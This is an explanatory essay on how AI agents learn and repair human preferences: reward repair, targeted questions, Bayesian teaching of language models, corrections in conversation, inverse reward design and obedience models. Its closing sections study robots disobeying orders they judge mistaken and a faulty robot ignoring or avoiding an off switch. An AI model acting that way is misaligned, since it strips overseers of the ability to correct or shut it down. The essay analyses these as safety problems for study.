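Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the agent's behaviour stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy by the person's true standard. The person has already compared that behaviour with the reference policy by then. The repaired reward function fits those comparisons and ranks the behaviour highest, so the person can't have judged it worse than the reference policy.

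The proof assumes error-free judgements, comparisons between all possible runs of the two policies, a repaired score that fits every comparison, and training that finds the best behaviour under that score. It doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will ever settle. A separate proof shows that the regret of a version that explores more widely grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. That version requires scores that are linear in known features, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't use it in their main experiments.

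They tested PBRR on four simulated tasks, with a program making the comparisons:

| Task | Error in the original reward function | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | Counts dry tomatoes as watered when the agent is at the sprinkler | 361 |
| Directing self-driving cars | Rewards average speed, so the cars block a slip road to keep others off the motorway | 361 |
| Giving insulin | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health | 1,521 |
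| Setting lockdown rules | Leaves out the political cost of restrictions | 6,241 |

After two rounds, PBRR did better than every alternative on three tasks and matched learning from scratch on the traffic task. In a follow-up with nine runs per method, it beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round on every task except traffic. No alternative significantly beat it on any task once the comparisons had begun.

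Learning from scratch was less stable. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato world, the reward function learned this way rewarded standing on a tomato square, because runs that visited more of these squares always won. The agent then stayed on one tomato square, although only the first visit waters the plant. The faulty reward function had an error about the sprinkler, but it already treated tomatoes correctly, and PBRR kept that part.

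PBRR needs some correct information to start from. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reversed part of the reward function by giving three tomato squares negative scores, PBRR still came close to the best possible result but needed more comparisons. It did not come close when they used a random neural network as the reward function. That failure seems to conflict with the arm's success under a random prior. The reason may be that random values drawn afresh at each step tend to cancel out over a clip, while a random network gives the same false score every time the agent returns to a square. They did not test a fully reversed reward function.

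The quality of the reference policy mattered less. Replacing it with a randomly initialised one left performance largely unchanged, even though PBRR is then guaranteed only to match random behaviour. On the insulin task, performance eventually fell when an agent trained on the repaired score for many more steps than PBRR had used during repair.

### Asking about the features in doubt

Hundreds of comparisons per round are too many for most people. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use about ten by first identifying which parts of the reward are uncertain. Their reward function is a weighted sum of a few known *features*, such as a robot's distance from a laptop or how upright it holds a cup. The robot starts with ten demonstrations, in which the teacher may have attended to some features and neglected others.

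A diagnostic step sorts the features into three groups, and the robot treats each group differently:

- It keeps what it learned about features that the person taught well.
- It discards what it learned about neglected features and treats every weight as equally plausible.
- It assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance from an apple, have weights near zero. A language model picks these out by majority vote over ten replies.

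The robot then asks the person to compare two movements, chosen so that the answer should give it the most information about the weights. Since it is now uncertain mainly about the neglected features, its questions focus on them.

Merker and colleagues tested this in simulation on two carrying tasks, in 20 set-ups that each had one or two neglected features. They measured the true reward of the movements that each robot ranked highest. After five questions, the targeted robot scored 13.0% higher than a robot that kept everything it had learned from the demonstrations, and after ten it scored 11.3% higher. The largest lead was 30.8%, after four questions in a set-up where the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them.

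If the diagnosis wrongly flags a feature that the person taught well, the robot discards something it had learned correctly. This happened with the height of a coffee cup above the table. The robot started out worse than one with a perfect diagnosis, and it needed the person's answers to relearn what it had already learned from the demonstrations.

Missing a neglected feature is probably worse, because the diagnosis then leads the robot to keep a misleading weight and treat it as reliable. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that diagnostic errors carry over into the robot's beliefs, and suggest updating the diagnosis as answers arrive.

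The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about, for example by asking them to focus on the distance to the laptop. In a study with 12 people who each answered ten questions per task, targeted questions and explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the robot was given the correct diagnosis, so the study doesn't show what happens when an explanation directs people to the wrong feature. A person who follows such an explanation ignores the feature that needs correcting, so their answers contain no evidence about it.

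Even when the diagnosis is correct, too many explanations can do harm. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers taught the robot about that feature but not how to balance it against the others.

### Thousands of comparisons or a few answers

The table below compares the feedback in these experiments, assuming that each comparison takes a person ten seconds (a guess).

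| Method | Comparisons | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions, after ten demonstrations | 5 to 10 | Under 2 minutes |
| Residual reward model with human judges | 400 | About 1 hour |
| Residual reward model with a reversed prior, until its judgements were nearly all right | About 500 | About 1.4 hours |
| The same model's full allowance | 5,000 | About 14 hours |
| Reward repair, one round | 361 to 6,241 | 1 to 17 hours |

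CLIPR's interview, by contrast, has at most 15 messages, though CLIPR also gets a lot of feedback from the right answers it receives after its decisions. A sentence such as "Cold, always" can give more information than a comparison because it covers every future drink, while a comparison supplies at most one *bit*, the information in a yes-or-no answer.

The number of unknowns matters at least as much as the form of the answer. Merker and colleagues need only ten comparisons because their robot has just eight weights to learn in each simulated task. A neural network has to learn scores for a huge number of combinations of positions and movements, and it needs new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes. But a robot that relies on a few known features can consider only a small set of possible reward functions. If the person cares about noise and no feature measures it, the robot can't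 learn that preference, however many answers it gets.

A good prior reduces the need for feedback. Cao and colleagues cut each batch from 50 comparisons to five, and the arm still succeeded at least 85% of the time with a hand-written or GPT-5 prior, while PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. Good priors also gave some protection against mistaken answers. With 10% of the answers wrong, the hand-written prior kept success on the button task at 98.8%, compared with 16.0% for a method without a prior. With 15% wrong, the two rates fell to 46.0% and 2.3%.

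A reversed prior would not protect against mistaken answers, because it pushes in the same direction they do. Cao and colleagues tested it only with a program whose answers were always right. Their human judges worked with a normal prior, on a window-opening task. In some comparisons, most judges chose the clip with the lower official score because the other movement looked clumsy.

If the reward function is completely reversed, one verbal answer could replace most of those 500 comparisons. A designer who suspects a sign error can ask, "Should the hand move towards the button or away from it?" and change the sign. Comparisons are more useful when nobody can describe what is wrong with the reward function.

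## What feedback leaves uncorrected

An agent usually learns that a rule is wrong when the rule causes a mistake and the person objects. But some wrong rules can cause a mistake only in rare situations, and some mistakes draw no objection. Even when the person objects, the agent's language model may make little use of the objection. A better intervention gate or verification gate wouldn't solve these problems.

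### Rules that few requests test

Suppose an agent starts with all seven of a person's preferences reversed. Five concern everyday drinks and snacks, and each decides 19% of requests. A preference about what to serve visiting children decides 4%, and one about avoiding nuts when a certain friend visits decides 1%. If requests are independent, a preference that decides a share *q* of them has a (1 − *q*)⁵⁰ chance of not coming up in the first 50.

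| Share of requests the preference decides | Chance that its rule is untested after 50 decisions | Decisions needed for a 95% chance of a test |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.003% | 15 |
| 4% | 13% | 74 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |

There is a 66% chance that at least one of the two rare rules is still untested after 50 decisions. If the agent has repaired the other five rules by then, it gets at least 95% of requests right. It started at 0%, so it has closed at least 95% of the gap to a perfect list. It is hard to tell from this score that the agent might still serve nuts to someone with an allergy.

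An agent could count how often each rule has determined a choice, and ask the person about any rule that has never determined one. In this example, it would need to ask about fewer than one rule on average after 50 decisions. But the count can't reveal a preference that is missing from the list.

A request can also involve a rule without testing it properly. In an example from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), a choice between two flights is direct evidence about price if they differ only in price, but can be harder to interpret if they differ in several ways.

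### When a wrong rule keeps evidence away

Someone who keeps getting hot coffee may stop asking the agent for drinks. Suppose each request has a 20% chance of being for a drink, and this chance halves every time the agent brings the wrong one. The agent waits an average of 5 requests for its first drink order, then 10, 20 and 40 for the next three. If it needs four objections before it doubts its rule, it gets them after 75 requests on average, compared with 20 if the person had kept asking for drinks at the original rate. Its accuracy goes up in the meantime, because drink orders, which it gets wrong, make up a smaller share of its requests.

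The problem is worse if the agent also does the shopping. An agent that wrongly believes the person dislikes herbal tea doesn't buy any, so herbal tea is never an option when the person asks for a drink. Even if the person names the best available drink after every decision, it will never be herbal tea.

Measures of success can also give little weight to rare situations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that watches a person's choices and predicts their preferences. One of the paper's measures weights each situation by the square root of its share of past rounds, because the program has less data about rare situations. A situation that made up 81% of past rounds gets a weight of 0.9, and one that made up 1% gets 0.1. This is fair to the program, but the program can score well while being wrong about the friend with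 the allergy.

### Models that learn little from repeated choices

Qiu and colleagues tested whether language models serve a person better as they see more of that person's choices. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A simulated user then revealed which flight they preferred. Each of the 624 simulated users had a fixed set of likes and dislikes. After every round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without giving it feedback.

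The models were compared with a Bayesian Assistant, a program that starts by treating all 624 profiles as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each choice. Its accuracy rose from 58% after the first round to 81% after the fifth. Guessing would give 33%. Most of the eight language models improved little or not at all. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%. The best, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%, the same accuracy the Bayesian Assistant had after its first round. Neither prompting the models to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds made a meaningful difference.

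Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models in two ways. One version learned from the flights that users actually preferred, and the other from the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. They call the second method *Bayesian teaching*. The table shows accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
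|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The models learned more from Bayesian guesses, including wrong ones, than from right answers. After one choice, nobody can be sure what a user wants. A right answer at that stage trains the model to pick a flight that the evidence may not support, whereas a Bayesian guess follows from the evidence. The skill also carried over to tasks outside the training. Gemma's final accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotels, and from 54% to 73% on products from a simulated web shop.

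Qiu and colleagues also asked models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculated recommendations from these ratings. This generally worked better than asking for a recommendation directly, which somewhat supports writing preferences down.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined what the training changes inside Gemma. They used simple statistical models called linear probes to read beliefs about the user from Gemma's internal activity. Both trained versions had such beliefs, but the version trained on Bayesian guesses had beliefs closer to the Bayesian Assistant's. The other version's recommendations didn't use all the information in its beliefs.

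The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the other version. Replacing one of a user's choices with a random one did not significantly change either version's accuracy, but replacing three significantly reduced it for both.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes training a model to copy a Bayesian program that also asks questions. To recommend a film, the trained model first writes estimates of how much each feature matters to the person, then scores every film and picks the highest. A person could spot a reversed preference in those estimates before it led to a bad recommendation.

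All the models in the flight tests are now old. Tsvilodub and colleagues reused the earlier models, so it isn't clear whether the best current ones would also stop improving after one round.

### Corrections in the middle of a conversation

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) began the newer research on corrections during a conversation with *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete message or in pieces over several turns. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later says that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

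Average performance fell from 90% when models received complete messages to 65% when they received the same information in pieces over several messages. When the researchers put all the pieces in one message, models did about 95% as well as with the original wording, so the rewording explained little of the loss. The models tended to guess missing details, propose a full answer too early, and keep relying on it after the user supplied the real details, so such a guess acts like an unwritten initial rule.

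Repeating earlier messages helped only a little. GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it got the whole task at once, 59.1% when it got the task in pieces, and 65.3% when the user also repeated everything said so far in each message. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misread what users intend rather than lack ability, and they report that a method that targets this mismatch recovers much of the loss.

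The problem persists in 2026 models, though its size depends a lot on the task. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models with simulated users who revealed details, changed details and switched tasks, twice each per conversation. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths. On 50 software engineering tasks, its accuracy fell from 86% to 80%, a drop of three tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved one fewer.

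*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a change of mind from the effect of a long conversation. In one example, a shopper who is buying four bags suggests buying two instead, then either confirms the change or drops the idea. The table shows average accuracy on 414 tasks for eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

| How the model received the task | Accuracy |
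|---|---|
| One message | 91.7% |
| Several turns, no change | 55.4% |
| Several turns, with extra clarification but no change | 51.0% |
| Several turns, change suggested and accepted | 49.9% |
| Several turns, change suggested and rejected | 47.4% |

Rejected suggestions did more harm than accepted ones. Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that models got right without the suggestion but wrong with it. After a rejected suggestion, 60% of these wrong answers contained the rejected detail, while after an accepted one, 31% contained the old detail.

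Most of the loss came from spreading the task over several turns, and the test itself may have caused part of that loss. On the database tasks, five quite different models all scored between 42% and 43% over several turns, which suggests that something other than ability limited their scores. On coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93%.

In one of their comparisons, the eight models averaged 90.9% when a single message stated the changed task from the start, and 85.1% when the message stated the old task and then added the change. The first message is like a rewritten rule, and the second is like an old rule with a correction underneath. Averaged over the four kinds of task, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well with both, but each lost roughly 5 points on maths when the old detail was still there. Rewriting the rule, as CLIPR does, therefore seems a safer way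 to store a correction, even for strong models.

Credit assignment helps in conversations too. According to *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), earlier studies found that models struggle to correct their own errors without outside feedback but can often fix one when given its location.

### What silence is worth

People don't object to every mistake. Suppose a person objects to 30% of the wrong drinks an agent brings and, on a whim, to 2% of the right ones. An objection is then 15 times as likely if the agent's rule is wrong as if it is right. The person says nothing 70% of the time if the rule is wrong and 98% of the time if it is right, so each drink accepted without objection multiplies the odds that the rule is wrong by 0.71, and it takes about eight of these to offset one objection.

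An agent that knows these rates can still recover. If it starts at 99 to 1 in favour of a wrong rule, it reaches even odds after about eight drinks on average. But if it counts every silence as approval, it sees 70% approval for hot coffee and has no reason to change its rule. If the person never objects, their silence carries no information.

When people do object, their timing can be informative. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's movements. Existing methods mostly compare the corrected movement with the one the robot had planned. Wang also compared moments before the person stepped in, assuming the person thought the robot's behaviour had either steadily worsened or improved for a while and then worsened.

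The corrected movements were particularly useful for working out the person's goal, and the moments before the interruption were useful for predicting when someone would step in. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, even with people whose corrections weren't in the training data.

A person might stop the agent as it reaches for the kettle. They had let it take out a cup and a tea bag, so they probably object to the heat. If they wait to object until the tea is on the table, the agent has less evidence about what they object to.

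An interruption can still mislead an agent because, as Wang notes, people's decisions to intervene don't always match whether the robot is failing. A correction also shows only that the person prefers the corrected behavior to what the robot was doing. Someone who puts ice in a coffee they didn't want may just be making the best of it, in which case an agent that concludes they like iced coffee has replaced one wrong rule with another.

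### People who are still finding out what they like

A person who has just started drinking tea may try jasmine on Monday, mint on Tuesday and green tea on Wednesday before settling on mint. An agent that writes a rule on Monday will wrongly conclude that the person prefers jasmine, even though they chose it freely and the agent recorded the choice correctly. The early choices can also count against a later, correct rule for mint at the verification gate.

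Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what an agent can learn by watching such a person. They assume the person's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so the person eventually chooses almost as well as possible. The agent sees the choices but not how much the person enjoyed them.

A very simple strategy is enough to find the person's favourite. In each round, the agent recommends whatever the person chose in the round before:

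1. In the first round, the agent has nothing to copy, so it may lose up to 1 point, if rewards run from 0 to 1.
2. In every later round, it loses exactly what the person lost one round earlier.
3. Its total loss is therefore at most 1 plus the person's own total regret.

If the person's regret over *T* rounds is at most √*T*, the agent loses at most 11 points in 100 rounds and 101 in 10,000. The upper bound on its average loss per round falls from 0.11 to about 0.01.

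The agent can't count on learning how much the person likes options other than their favorite. Suppose someone always drinks iced tea, which is worth 1 point to them. They would make the same choices whether water was worth 0.9 or 0.1. However long the agent watches, any value it gives water will be off by at least 0.4 in one of those cases. The error starts to matter when tea is unavailable and the agent has to choose another drink.

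Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a better result for people who sometimes choose what they like less. In this second model, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β*r*), where *r* is the value the person currently gives it and β measures how consistently they choose the option they value most. If β is 1 and the person chooses tea twice as often as water, they value tea about 0.69 points more. The researchers prove that estimates based on these frequencies become accurate if the person's opinions settle quickly enough.

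In both models, the person can try things and learn from the results. An agent that acts on a wrong rule can prevent this. Someone who gets hot coffee every day may never find out that they would like iced tea, so they have no reason to object to the coffee.

### When answers and choices disagree

What people say they like can also differ from what they choose. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their flight preferences and then make five choices. Every model and the Bayesian Assistant predicted these choices less well than they predicted simulated users' choices. The researchers attribute this to choices that didn't match the stated preferences.

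A person's inconsistency limits how accurate any list of rules can be. If a person goes against their own stated preferences a quarter of the time, an agent with a perfect record of those preferences will be right only 75% of the time. Investigating the errors may then lead to a correct rule being blamed, or rewritten to fit the person's careless choices.

The Bayesian Assistant had particular trouble with inconsistent choices. It checks whether each profile is compatible with the user's choice, so one careless click can count decisively against the right profile. The language models trained to imitate it did better with human users than it did.

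Untrained models started well with human users but didn't improve over the rounds. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, such models often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. This assumption works fairly well on average because many people do want cheap flights. It fails for people who would pay more to leave later in the day, and their choices don't change the model's assumption.

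Sometimes a person has no preference until the agent asks. Someone who has never thought about the temperature of their drinks may answer "cold" because it was the last word in the question. The agent writes a rule, the person gets used to cold drinks, and later choices agree with the rule. Feedback can't show that the rule was wrong, because the person had no preference for the rule to match when the agent wrote it.

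The agent could test for this by asking again a few weeks later with the options in the other order, or by offering both drinks and seeing which one the person takes. If the answer changes, the agent should treat its rule as a guess. Testing takes up the person's time, so it makes most sense for rules that decide many requests.

### Why simulated users hide these problems

An agent can recover well in tests with a simulated user and still do badly with a person who rarely complains. A simulated user with a fixed profile has its preferences before the agent asks about them, and they don't change as the user tries things. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the simulated user also objects to every mistake. Researchers often write the test requests around the profile, so the requests test most of the user's preferences. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own simulation, where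 the user always supplies enough information by the end, and expect larger losses in real conversations.

Simulated users can also be less consistent than they look, because the language model playing the user has to turn a written description into particular answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked whether such answers fit together. They gave models a short description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways:

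- What is the most this person would pay for this item?
- How much would the price of offer B have to change for this person to be indifferent between offers A and B?

The answers to the first question imply an answer to the second. Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay up to $500 for flight A, which costs $400, and up to $420 for flight B, which costs $350. A is then worth $100 more to the person than its price, and B $70 more, so B would have to be $30 cheaper to match A. If the model instead answers that B could cost $20 more and still match A, its answer implies that the person would choose B, while its estimates imply that they would choose A.

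Ford and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 300 questions each, asking every question 15 times to average out random variation. They compared the two kinds of answer for 48 pairs of offers. Depending on the model, the answers disagreed by more than chance would explain for 42% to 88% of the pairs. The number of pairs for which the answers clearly favoured opposite offers ranged from one for GPT-5.5 to six for Claude Opus 4.8.

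The models answered every question separately, so the study didn't test simulated users in conversation. It also didn't include people, who give different answers too when the wording changes. It therefore can't show whether models are less consistent than the people they stand in for, or which of two conflicting answers a real person would accept.

Simulated users' inconsistency probably matters most when their profiles leave trade-offs open. CLIPR's simulated user has few ways to contradict itself about a plain statement such as "wants drinks cold". Kurmaz's simulated car buyers worked from a description of their motives, so the wording of a question could have affected their answers more. An agent that asked a second question to check the first answer might then change a correct rule because the simulated user had contradicted itself.

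Researchers could make these tests more realistic by having the simulated user ignore most mistakes, change its favourites as it tries new things, and rarely ask for some of the items in its profile. They would still need records of real people to decide how often each of these should happen. Ford and colleagues recommend checking a model's judgements about a person against human judgements where possible.

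## What unreliable specifications mean for value learning

Even with feedback, a wrong rule can stay in place for months, so an agent also needs a good way to act on instructions that nobody has corrected yet. This is one of the problems of *value learning*, which means working out what people want from what they do, say and write. Value learning usually starts with a *specification*, such as a list of rules or a reward function. An agent can follow the specification literally or treat it as evidence of what its writer intended.

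### Treating the stated reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She is thinking only of dirt and grass, so her reward function has no penalty for lava. When the robot later comes across lava, it drives into it.

Alice could have written the same reward function whether or not she minded lava, since lava never came up in her tests. Its absence from the reward function is therefore no evidence that lava is safe. *Inverse reward design* turns this idea into a calculation. It assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in the situations they have in mind, and gives each candidate *w* for the intended reward a probability:

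P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) ÷ Z(w)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w̃ | The reward function the designer wrote |
| M̃ | The situation the designer had in mind |
| φ̃ | The behaviour that w̃ leads to in M̃, with an average total for each feature, such as squares of grass crossed |
| w·φ̃ | The score of that behaviour if *w* is what the designer really wants |
| β | How good the agent assumes the designer is at writing reward functions |
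| Z(w) | The sum of exp(β w·φ) over every reward function the designer could have written |
| P(w) | The prior probability of *w* |

Dividing by Z(w) stops a candidate from gaining probability just because it gives every behaviour a high score.

Suppose someone sets up a serving agent in a kitchen that has only iced tea and hot coffee. They could write a reward of 1 point for cold drinks or 1 point for hot ones, and they choose cold. The agent considers two hypotheses. Either nuts don't matter, or the person has an allergy and a drink with nuts loses 10 points.

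In this kitchen, the stated reward for cold drinks leads to iced tea, which is worth 1 point whether or not the person has a nut allergy. The other reward would have led to hot coffee, which is worth 0 points in both cases. With β set to 2, the chance that the person writes the reward for cold drinks is e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 88%, with or without an allergy. The agent's prior, say 95% for no allergy and 5% for an allergy, therefore doesn't change. The stated reward is evidence against the person wanting hot drinks, because someone who wanted them would have written it only 12% of the time.

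Later, the tea runs out and the choice is between iced almond milk and hot coffee.

| Drink | Stated reward | If nuts don't matter (95%) | If the person has an allergy (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iced almond milk | 1 | 1 | −9 | 0.5 |
| Hot coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that follows the specification literally serves the almond milk. So does an agent that maximises the average reward across its hypotheses, because averaging produces a single reward function that no longer shows that the hypotheses disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have their robot sample candidate reward functions and choose the action with the best worst case, which in the kitchen example is serving hot coffee.

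They tested this approach on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot drove onto lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings. The problem became much harder when the reward depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

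### What caution costs

In the kitchen example, the cautious agent gives up an average of 0.5 points by serving coffee, and 95 out of 100 people get a drink they like less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They expect the robot could make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions.

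If the agent asked about nuts, it could serve almond milk to the 95% and coffee to the rest, for an average of 0.95 points. So the question is worth asking if the inconvenience to the person is less than 0.45 points. Asking also doesn't require the agent to doubt any of its rules, because none of them covers nuts. An agent can be certain that the person wants cold drinks and still ask about nuts.

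A technical weakness of the worst-case method is that it compares scores between reward functions whose zero points are arbitrary. Adding 20 points to every drink under the allergy hypothesis doesn't change what an allergic person prefers. But almond milk would then score 11 under that hypothesis and coffee 20, so each drink's lowest score would come from the other hypothesis, and the agent would serve the almond milk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues address this by scoring all candidates against a common reference point. In their preliminary tests, the average behaviour from the training map worked best as that reference point.

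### Why reversed rules are harder than missing ones

Inverse reward design handles omissions much better than reversals. Suppose the person wants cold drinks, but a mistake in the interview produces a reward for hot ones. The method assumes that the stated reward worked well in the original kitchen, so with β at 2 it multiplies the odds that the person wants hot drinks by 7.4. An agent that started undecided would be 88% sure of the wrong answer. That is still better than following the stated reward with no doubt, because later feedback can correct the agent more easily.

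Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the related criticism that inverse reward design requires the stated reward to produce nearly optimal behaviour already. Their reward repair method does not have this requirement, but it needs comparisons from the user. A designer could also keep the inference used in inverse reward design and add a small probability that the whole specification is reversed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors of this kind to future work.

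The model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is less restrictive. It treats the stated reward as a random approximation of the true one, and assumes only that, for a given true reward, the approximation doesn't depend on the environment in which the agent will act. The stated reward can therefore be the reverse of the true one, but an agent would need a more specific model of designers' mistakes to work out what the designers want.

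### Uncertainty as a reason to obey

Uncertainty might also make an agent easier to correct. If it doesn't know what someone wants, their orders and objections are useful information, so it has a reason to listen. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined the limits of this reason in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017).

In the model, a person gives the robot an order in each round, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The person knows their own preferences but sometimes makes mistakes. The chance of each order is proportional to exp(value ÷ noise), so the person is more likely to order better options. The robot estimates the person's preferences from the orders and does whatever is best according to that estimate.

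Suppose tea is worth 2 points to someone and coffee is worth nothing. With the noise set to 2, as in most of Milli and colleagues' simulations, the person orders tea 73% of the time and coffee 27% of the time. A robot that always obeys earns 1.46 points on average. A robot that has learned that the person likes tea can serve it every time and earn 2.

Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct, acting on its best estimate of the person's preferences is never worse on average than obeying blindly, and is better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. The robot can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. It obeys less as it learns more, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

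Now suppose the coffee orders are deliberate. The person has to drive at night on 27% of days, and on those days coffee is worth 2 points and tea is worth nothing. The robot receives the same orders as before, and if it has no feature for night driving, it again concludes that ordering coffee is a slip.

| Robot | Average if coffee orders are slips | Average if they are deliberate |
|---|---|---|
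| Always obeys | 1.46 | 2 |
| Always serves tea | 2 | 1.46 |

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models of a person's preferences lacked relevant features obeyed less often than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still reached the best possible result in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

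### Falling back on obedience

A missing feature can make a reasonable order look irrational. Suppose a robot scores drinks only by size, with a fixed number of points per millilitre. The large drink scores highest if that number is positive, and the small one does if it is negative. No number makes the medium drink score higher than both of the others, so the robot has no reason to follow an order for one.

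Milli and colleagues use orders like this to detect missing features. Their robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasted ten orders in their experiment. For each order, it also checks whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had ever received. The robot estimates preferences by *maximum likelihood*, picking the ones that make the orders most probable, so it should obey a first order whenever some preferences it can consider would make that order best. If too many orders fail this check, the robot is probably missing a feature, and it keeps obeying permanently.

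This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when it had all the right features. But the check wouldn't help the night driver, because each coffee order makes sense for somebody who likes coffee. Every order passes, and after the initial period the robot starts replacing coffee with tea.

Permanent obedience also has a drawback. If the coffee orders really are slips, the obedient robot loses 0.54 points per order compared with one that has learned the person's taste. For a drink, that is a small loss in exchange for protection against a missing feature. The loss can be much larger when an order is dangerous, as in Milli and colleagues' example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual.

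### When an agent ignores the off switch

An agent is *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down, despite any incentive it may have to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes this definition from work by Soares and colleagues. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over disobedience by uncertain agents, citing Milli and colleagues for the view that it is a feature and Ryan Carey for the view that it is a bug.

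In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot learns a person's reward function by interacting with them. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that uncertainty is a poor safeguard when the robot's model contains a mistake.

In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The unknown θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 points or −50. The person knows θ, and the robot can learn about it from their orders. But in 10% of cases the robot's reward function contains a sign error, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

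The faulty robot expects the risky action to bring 2 or 54 points. Both are more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and losing 50 points in those cases lowers the average by 2.5 points. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the person averages about −1 point.

Carey then adds an off switch that the person can use after the risky choice but before the damage:

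| Off switch | What the faulty robot does when θ = 1 | Person's average result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey it | Ignores it | Negative |
| The robot has to obey it | Shuts down | 0.9 points with a simple strategy |
| The robot has to obey it but can avoid the place where it works | Avoids that place | Negative |

The simple strategy in the second row is to order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This earns 1 point from a working robot and nothing from a faulty one.

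The robot is uncertain about θ, but the mistake is in a sign that it treats as certainly correct, so nothing the person does can convince it otherwise. Milli and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, because it requires the robot's beliefs to be correct given the evidence. Carey notes that a bad prior over θ can cause the same problem. For example, a robot that starts out certain that θ is 0 will dismiss every warning order as a slip.

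### What a built-in switch needs

A switch that works regardless of the robot's beliefs is safer, but Carey finds no easy way to stop the robot from avoiding it. A large reward for shutting down would make working robots shut down too, so the person would gain nothing. Another option is to give the robot exactly the reward it would have expected if it had carried on from the place where the switch works. The robot then accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, but it avoids the switch if doing so brings even a tiny benefit, perhaps because it can reuse the switch's parts.

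Carey also shows how a mistake can go undetected during the initial period of obedience. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. The person chooses the good action every time, and the robot appears to predict this perfectly. When it starts acting for itself, it always performs the bad one.

He therefore recommends a small, separately verified module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else. Even when its reward function or prior is wrong, the robot should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. The person still has to notice the problem in time to order a shutdown.

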